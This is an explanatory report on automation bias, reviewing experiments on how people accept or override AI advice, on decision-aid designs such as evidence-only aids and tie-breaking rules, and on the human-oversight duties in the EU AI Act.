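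Every group was less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. With two possible answers, overriding such an AI improves accuracy only if people reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate they reject right advice. The ratio was 1.4 with the plainest display and 1.6 with the richest. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends separating the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Here, people with the richest display could have gained eight percentage points by accepting all the advice. To exceed 75%, they would have had to be much better at telling right advice from wrong. Even a d′ (a measure of that ability) of 1, with the best possible threshold, would have given only about 78%.

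Mishra and colleagues say that the AI was more accurate than the average participant. That is likely, but nobody judged the cars without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the AI helped.

Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Overrides of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not statistically significant. These results suggest that explanations mainly affected responses to right advice. However, participants saw three times as much right advice as wrong advice, which made a change in their response to wrong advice harder to detect. The researchers also found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on acceptance of right and wrong advice.

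### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to accept more of that AI's advice would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them understand the advice.

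Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received the AI's advice also saw how confident it was, and some saw an explanation as well, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced its answer. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. With the AI's advice, people scored 89% when they saw only its confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighting. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

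Unlike the people who judged car prices, these participants did better than the AI alone. They learned the right answer after each question, earned a bonus for accuracy, and could see when the AI was unsure. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these conditions mattered, but both suggest that showing people an AI's explanation does little to help them notice its errors.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't verify the answer from the highlight, because the review may still end by calling the film terrible.

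Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had also been enough to achieve this. The results fit the theory very well, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stricter test would have people classify explanations before anyone measures their effect.

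The theory could explain the car results. A buyer who reads that a price is reasonable because of the low mileage can confirm the mileage, but not that the price is reasonable. Mishra and colleagues similarly say that the explanations in their study described how the AI reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort an explanation saved. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, usually with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path through the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

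Highlighting the path made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in the two smaller sizes. Small mazes are easy to solve, so highlighting saves little work. Giving the path as written directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because the directions are tedious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

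Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that over-reliance is not inevitable. In the largest mazes, highlighting also raised overall accuracy, so people had not just become more suspicious of everything. But the researchers had designed the explanations to expose every mistake. An AI that misprices a car may give a reason with no visible flaw, and highlighting cannot reveal the error in that case.

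Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias and can reinforce misplaced trust, whereas putting more effort into checking tends to help. In one of these studies, 93 people selected job candidates with an AI's help, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly chose more accurately. This doesn't prove that checking improved their choices, because careful people may also be better at choosing candidates. A dashboard with separate scores for education, skills and personality led to more checking than a single overall score, but not to better choices.

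The studies in this review most often measured automation bias as agreement with wrong advice, which also falls when people become warier of all advice. For example, Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made people think harder, in one version by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got ordinary explanations. Romeo and Conti report that the two groups did about equally well when the AI was right, but Vasconcelos and colleagues say the experiment also reduced reliance on right suggestions. If it did, the extra effort may have done more to make people wary of all suggestions than to help them tell right ones from wrong ones.

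Berger and colleagues measured both d′ and c in 16 datasets from experiments with explanations, eight of them from Bansal's work. They found no clear overall pattern in either measure, so explanations don't always make people more accepting. Still, they often do. Solomon's participants chose more of an exercise aid's suggestions when its logic seemed clear to them. Longer chatbot explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

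### When two assessments agree

The separate photo-based and specification-based verdicts on car prices changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts agreed. The table combines the groups with and without explanations.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: wrong advice accepted | 62.5% | 75.0% |
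| Verdicts conflicted: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflicted: wrong advice accepted | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Mishra and colleagues expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, by warning people to look more closely. Instead, people seem to have ignored conflict and, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, treated agreement as proof that the advice was right.

Outside this experiment, agreement is often a sign that an answer is right. Suppose two assessments of a question with two possible answers are each right 70% of the time and err independently. They agree in 58% of cases and are right in 84% of those cases (0.49 ÷ 0.58). In Berger's ten datasets, the AI was right about 85% of the time when it agreed with a person's own answer and 62% of the time when it disagreed.

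Participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had removed this relationship. Giving some weight to agreement was therefore reasonable by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, which judges a decision by what the person could have expected. With a different set of cars, the same behaviour could have made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose the advice were right 90% of the time when the separate verdicts agreed and 60% when they conflicted, with equal numbers of each, so that it was still right 75% of the time overall. If people accepted advice at the rates in the table, showing the separate verdicts would raise d′ from about 0.39 to 0.51. In the experiment, showing them left d′ at about 0.3.

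Agreement between two assessments is stronger evidence when the assessments are more independent. Both verdicts on the cars came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about the market twice. If the second assessment in the 70% example copied the first half the time, the two would agree more often but be right only 75% of the time when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people were as convinced by sources that relied on each other as by separate ones, although the instructions had told them to count only separate support.

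People's response to conflict is harder to defend. If agreement makes advice more likely to be right, conflict must make it less likely to be right. Someone who accepts more advice after seeing agreement should therefore accept less after seeing conflict, but participants accepted about as much as people who couldn't see the separate verdicts. The fuller display may have raised their trust in the AI in general while the conflict lowered it by a similar amount. Participants may also have assumed that the overall advice had already resolved the conflict, or they may not have looked at the separate verdicts. The researchers didn't record whether they looked.

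Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about the advice's reliability. This would avoid making people more likely to accept the advice, as showing agreement did. It would help them catch errors only if conflict predicts errors in that system, which its designers would have to measure first.

Berger and colleagues propose another option, in which a person decides without seeing the AI's answer, so that their agreement with the AI is more informative. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Using decisions that people had already made without advice, the researchers calculated that this would be about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It would require a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. On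 cases the AI got wrong, it would be about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because people often made the same mistakes without seeing the AI's answer.

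## Decision aids that give evidence instead of a recommendation

When an AI recommends whether to buy a used car and explains why, the buyer still has to decide whether to believe the recommendation. Designers can change that task by showing only the evidence, withholding the recommendation until the person has decided, or combining the person's answer with the AI's using a fixed rule.

### Planning a route around a storm

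Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that were heading for thunderstorms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a program. All three showed current and forecast weather, let pilots sketch a route by clicking on navigation points, and calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The first version did only this. The second could also find a route on request, once the pilot had set limits on turbulence and rain. The third had all these tools and also proposed a route as soon as the pilot opened the case.

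The researchers chose one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program proposed a poor route. The route passed between two severe storms that could grow and merge, a risk the program ignored because it treated the forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the proposal chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request it and one of the ten who could only sketch. This looks like automation bias, but with groups of ten, the difference between four and one could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.30 by Fisher's exact test).

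A flight from Portland gives clearer evidence that pilots consider a narrower range of routes when a program suggests one. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the program, 18 took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further north. Four of these ten worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 did.

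Layton and colleagues traced this difference to one navigation point, where sketchers had to choose the next leg of the route. To do so, they zoomed in and saw how close the direct leg came to the storm. Several wondered aloud whether the storm might move further than forecast. Most pilots with a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake in this case, but the sketchers had considered a risk that most of the others had not.

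Pilots who receive a proposal sometimes consider more options than those who don't. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots who were automatically given a proposal worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of the pilots given a proposal tried going west, rejected that route because of turbulence near the end, and went back to the proposal without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that the western route would have been better. Layton and colleagues therefore think "over-reliance" is too shallow a label, because these pilots did not accept the proposal blindly but fell back on it when they found a fault in the alternative.

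Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported results from 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. They concluded that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options.

### Evidence for and against the user's own ideas

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision aids should usually not recommend anything. Miller compares two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller argues that current decision aids resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence.

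In what Miller calls hypothesis-driven support, a doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, would enter that diagnosis and see which of the patient's symptoms and test results support it and which count against it. The doctor could then do the same for a blood clot in the lung. The aid might help narrow a long list of possible diagnoses, but it would not pick one.

Like Solomon, Miller notes that people who receive a recommendation must judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the aid's reasoning is sound. Ordinary explanations help them judge the reasoning, whereas Miller wants aids to help them diagnose the patient. The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then examine them one at a time, and good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it. A recommendation can interrupt this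 process by fixing their attention on a single option.

Withholding the recommendation does not completely remove the need to judge the aid. If the aid misreads a scan, it will supply false evidence, and the doctor has to notice. The choice of evidence can also amount to a recommendation, as when the aid shows six findings in favour of pneumonia and one against it. A doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis may get no help with it unless the aid suggests options, and suggesting them brings back some of the influence that Miller wants to avoid.

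Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely, have time to think about and are accountable for. It would suit a doctor with a puzzling case better than a radiologist with a hundred mammograms to read.

### Word puzzles with and without recommendations

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the proposal on 290 people in the UK. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present among them. The puzzles included words that seemed to fit a theme but didn't. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

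One group worked without AI, and three received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The fifth group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and how uncertain it was. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but they did differ in criterion (c), as the table shows. Each value in the table has a standard error of 0.06.

| | Criterion compared with no AI |
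|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 |

A hit in this experiment means correctly saying that a theme is present, whatever the AI advised. The criterion therefore measures how readily people report a theme, not how readily they accept advice, so its values can't be compared with those for car prices or chatbot answers. All three kinds of recommendation made people significantly readier to report a theme, while evidence alone did not. But the gap between evidence alone and a plain recommendation is only 0.10, which could be chance, while the gap with an explained recommendation is much clearer.

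Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias because the recommendations changed which errors people made but not how many. Their example is a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match and so accuses more innocent people.

But a lower criterion was not necessarily worse for these participants, because people without AI were extremely cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16. If their d′ were 1, a figure made up for illustration, they would have reported a theme in only 25% of the puzzles that had one and 5% of those that didn't. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. If half the puzzles had the theme, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to report a false theme than to miss a real one.

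Sensible use of the advice may also explain the shift. In this example, unaided people report a theme in 15% of puzzles. An AI that was right 70% of the time probably reported themes much more often, so anyone who took some of its advice would also have reported more.

People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′ but about the same criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. But the participants were all members of the public, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals such as forensic analysts.

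### A recommendation that comes after the evidence

An aid can also present the evidence first and a recommendation later. Zhang (2025) argues for this order in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, after several studies with pilots. One of these, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), examined how pilots decide where to divert a flight. Recommendations kept pilots from thinking beyond the system's limits and increased over-reliance. But a recommendation was useful when a pilot already favoured an airport and the system confirmed or challenged that choice.

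Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested late AI recommendations in simulated emergencies. Thirty-five clinicians judged whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, in 12 cases based on real patients. They heard a report of about 90 seconds on each case and had 30 seconds afterwards to finish answering. In some cases they had no AI. In the others, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In half of all cases, the display also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

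When the AI gave clinicians both information and recommendations, their odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which is not clearly different from no effect. This suggests that recommendations are worth including, but when Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two displays directly, the difference was not significant.

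The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. Most clinicians chose their final answers during the report, before any recommendation appeared. In the cases with recommendations, these early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for information alone and 56% without AI. The recommendations could not have influenced clinicians' first thoughts. Some clinicians corrected wrong early answers after seeing a recommendation, which removed those answers from the early group, but only 16 did so in about 400 decisions. Some of the improvement was therefore probably luck.

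### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler change is to keep the recommendation but make people think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this on 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements.

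Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to choose before seeing it and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The three did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and its third row is calculated from the others.

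| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still avoided barely half as many of the AI's mistakes as people who worked without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because people also seem to have made slightly less use of right suggestions (third row), which were three times as common as wrong ones. That five-point drop could be chance. If it is real, and people respond in the same way to a better AI, cognitive forcing would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

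Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the designs helped everyone equally by measuring need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people at both ends of this scale pick the right ingredient to remove. On the complete task, which included finding the best replacement, it raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. The rise from 3% to 6% among the rest was not significant.

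Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The six radiologists in Milan also made mistakes almost as often when they saw the AI's wrong rating after their own reading as when they saw it first.

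Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which people who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who have committed to an answer may stick to it, just as others stick to the AI's. In another study they cite, people who saw the AI's advice after making an initial decision were more likely to change their minds if they had more time. People who have to decide first and are then rushed may therefore make little use of the advice.

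### Combining separate answers by rule

If people handle advice poorly even after making their own decision, an organisation can withhold the advice. On this basis, Berger and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule in which a second person decides only if the first person and the AI disagree.

Let h be the first person's accuracy, a the AI's and t the tie-breaker's. If all three err independently and each case has two possible answers, the rule's accuracy is

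ha + [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a]·t

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, and the square brackets contain the share of cases where they disagree. If the person and the tie-breaker are each right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, the rule is right about 70% of the time, the same as the AI alone. If the tie-breaker is instead right 80% of the time, the rule is right 79% of the time.

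Berger and colleagues calculated the rule's results from their ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice. They did not test the rule in a workplace. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right in these cases, the tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time, while people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with it 53% of the time, compared with 20% for people who saw its advice.

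Scored with the same formulas as a person, the rule has a d′ of about 0.48, against 0.43 for people with advice, and a c of about −0.31, against 0.63. The rule is therefore hardly better than people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It outperforms them mainly because it sides with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 62% of disagreements. By these averages, the rule gets about 21 of every 34 disagreements right, the same as always siding with the AI. Its advantage over using the AI alone is that at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

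The rule helped most when the first person was a low performer, raising accuracy by 8 percentage points compared with giving that person advice. The gain was 1.9 points when the first person was a high performer. The tie-breaker's skill mattered even more. When the first person was a low performer, accuracy was about one point lower than with advice if the tie-breaker was also a low performer, but 17 points higher if the tie-breaker was a high performer. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases.

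The rule also did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews. People could barely distinguish these from real ones without help, so the tie-breakers were close to guessing and couldn't make good use of an accurate AI.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the rule uses a second person in about a third of cases and ordinary advice uses only one person. A fairer test would also give people who get the AI's advice a second opinion when they disagree with it. Real tie-breakers might also behave differently from the people in these datasets, who didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A real tie-breaker would know that each case was disputed and might guess which side the AI had taken.

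### Time, effort and lost advice

Working through evidence can take much longer than reading a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, and the extra time brought no significant gain in accuracy. In the emergency study, neither display slowed clinicians down, probably because the information appeared while they were listening to the report.

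The extra time may be worthwhile if people learn from it. Participants in Benk and Miller's experiment improved their d′ between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, and the group with evidence alone improved most. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing healthier meals, in which people learned more from an AI's explanations alone than they did without AI. People who received recommendations after making their own choice did not learn more. A hospital that trains junior doctors might therefore have a better reason to withhold recommendations than one that only wants the next decision to be right.

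Recommendations also take effort to use. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the pilots choosing where to divert, having to review the recommendations cancelled out the benefit of seeing good options. Cognitive forcing deliberately adds effort, and people rated those designs as more complex than designs that showed suggestions at once. People who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less, so an organisation that chose software by user ratings might reject the design that prevented the most errors.

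People can make worse choices without a recommendation, as some of the sketching pilots did. In another flight-planning case, the winds made it clearly better to go north of a storm. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds, although the program could display them. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher avoided the poor route by going around the whole storm, which took 24% more fuel than the better western route.

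People can also fail to use good advice when it comes late. In the emergency study, clinicians had already chosen the wrong answer in 66 decisions when a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected only 15 of them. Wrong recommendations misled them much less often, leading them to abandon only two of 31 right answers. Late recommendations may therefore do little harm, but they can't help much if most people have already made up their minds.

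The tie-breaking rule keeps more of the AI's good advice but also accepts more of its mistakes. It needs extra staff wherever one person now handles each case. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists already read every mammogram, the rule would save work, because the second radiologist would read only those on which the first radiologist and the AI disagree. But if the first radiologist and the AI both missed a cancer, nobody else would look at the image.

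Layton and colleagues suggest but did not test a compromise for flight planning. The program would work out the best route on each side of the storm and leave the pilot to compare them. Pilots would still benefit from the computer's search, and choosing between the routes might lead them to look at the weather more closely. But Layton and colleagues warn that pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen, and miss a better one or fail to notice that one of those shown is poor.

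## The EU AI Act's duty to guard against automation bias

An organisation can decide whether its staff see an AI's recommendation before or after they make up their own minds, or not at all. In the European Union, it will soon have less choice about oversight, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires humans to oversee high-risk systems. The article specifically mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but someone can know about the bias and still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

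### What the Act requires

A system can be high-risk because of what organisations use it for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas concerned, which include employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, border control and the courts. A European version of the bail algorithms and a program that ranks job applicants would probably both fall into this group. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device. This second group should include many diagnostic aids. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting program like Maven.

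The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. They must be free to ignore the system in any particular case, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier system needs stronger oversight.

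Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. If the system helps to make decisions about people in one of the listed areas, such as hiring, deployers must tell those people that it is being used.

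This division of duties between provider and deployer doesn't fit the causes of automation bias very well. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases overseers review in an hour and what happens to an overseer after a bad override. A judge who expects more blame for departing from an algorithm than for following it may follow it despite being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires "support" for overseers but sets no limit on their workload and doesn't mention automation bias.

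Article 14 also warns only about over-reliance, although under-reliance can do as much harm. In Berger's ten datasets, people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 81% of true matches but only 9% of false ones. If they always make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 90% and 30%. Reviewers are likely to share some mistakes, because a face that the system wrongly matches will often look like the right one to both of them.

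An experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 gives some reason to doubt that a second person helps, since two-person crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But the crews decided jointly, whereas the Act requires separate checks. The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

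### Later dates and unfinished standards

Under the amended *Article 113*, providers and deployers must comply with these rules from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Employers will therefore have to comply before most hospitals do. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed these dates from August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027.

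One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical documents describing how companies can meet the law's requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

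A draft standard on human oversight was open for public comment until October 7, 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which together take up less than a page. If the testing clause stays in the final standard, it could matter more than the awareness clause, because Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure the bias. The draft also has a clause on keeping reviewers independent in remote biometric identification, and the two-person rule depends on that independence.

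Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but guidelines on how to meet the requirements are still to come. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has published its own guide to Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

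The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the most concrete advice. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests limiting overseers' workload, giving them no other tasks while they review, and letting them halt a system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends measuring how many errors they catch. The checklist is for self-assessment, so completing it doesn't prove that an institution complies with the Act.

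### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

The simplest way to make overseers aware of automation bias is to warn them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning in the personnel-selection experiment that Romeo and Conti included in their review. The 93 participants, about three-quarters of them psychology students, each filled two jobs by choosing five of ten applicants, with help from a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability.

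The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third read that data protection law required them to check the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

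| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

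The warning led people to check more, although only some of the differences were statistically significant. For the first job, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the group with basic instructions. For the second, they spent about twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations. But they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job.

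The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the first job, the warned group chose an average of 0.29 more of the right applicants, and the reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7. People with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking, so someone who checked more would score higher on these questions whatever they thought of their final choices. The higher ratings could therefore reflect more checking, or they could mean that the warning made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

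People in the third group reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than those with basic instructions, and their choices were no better. In an earlier flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, however, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they are responsible for how they decide rather than for the outcome. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the third group expected questions about their reasoning. Participants may also have expected the researchers to evaluate them anyway, so a notice about responsibility would have added little.

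Other evidence on awareness is more encouraging. In the study of two-person crews, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid's output did better than those who received only prompts to verify and those who received no such instructions. In several simulations of industrial process control, people who had seen an aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards.

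Awareness of automation bias probably helps most when people have something reliable to check, like the gauges in the flight simulator. A recruiter who opens another page, by contrast, still has to judge what it means. When people rely less on an aid after seeing it fail, that is an improvement only if the advice they reject is mostly bad.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence suggesting that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. It treats helping users form accurate expectations as a possible but unproven remedy and makes no specific policy recommendations. It also warns that governments that act too early on AI risks may entrench measures that don't work. A duty of awareness could become such a measure if organisations treat an on-screen warning as sufficient.

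### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on loan and bail predictions with Yiling Chen, makes a stronger criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also create a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

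*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a related problem. Organisations often adopt an AI because they hope it will decide better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. If the AI is more accurate, staff have to be very selective about overriding it, as Lehner's calculation showed.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the person using the system, who typically had no say in buying it.

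Part of this criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the others. The EDPS likewise warns that oversight can't make up for a badly designed system. If people must often step in to prevent harm, it advises the institution not to use the system until it is fixed. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require evidence that real overseers can catch the system's errors. Unless standards or regulators add such a requirement, a provider might comply with Article 14 by supplying a well-designed override button that people seldom use when they should.

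Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too broad. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they could see records that the program had misread. People can catch such errors when they have facts that the system lacks and enough time to look at them. An agency could therefore decide where to put overseers by asking what they will know that the system doesn't. An overseer who knows nothing more than the system is unlikely to improve the decisions.

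Oversight can also be worthwhile even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. People turned down by an employer or a government agency may want a person to explain the decision and listen to their objections. The EDPS recommends an accessible way to appeal. An appeal can also bring in new facts, such as a qualification the system failed to recognise, and staff need to re-examine only the disputed cases.

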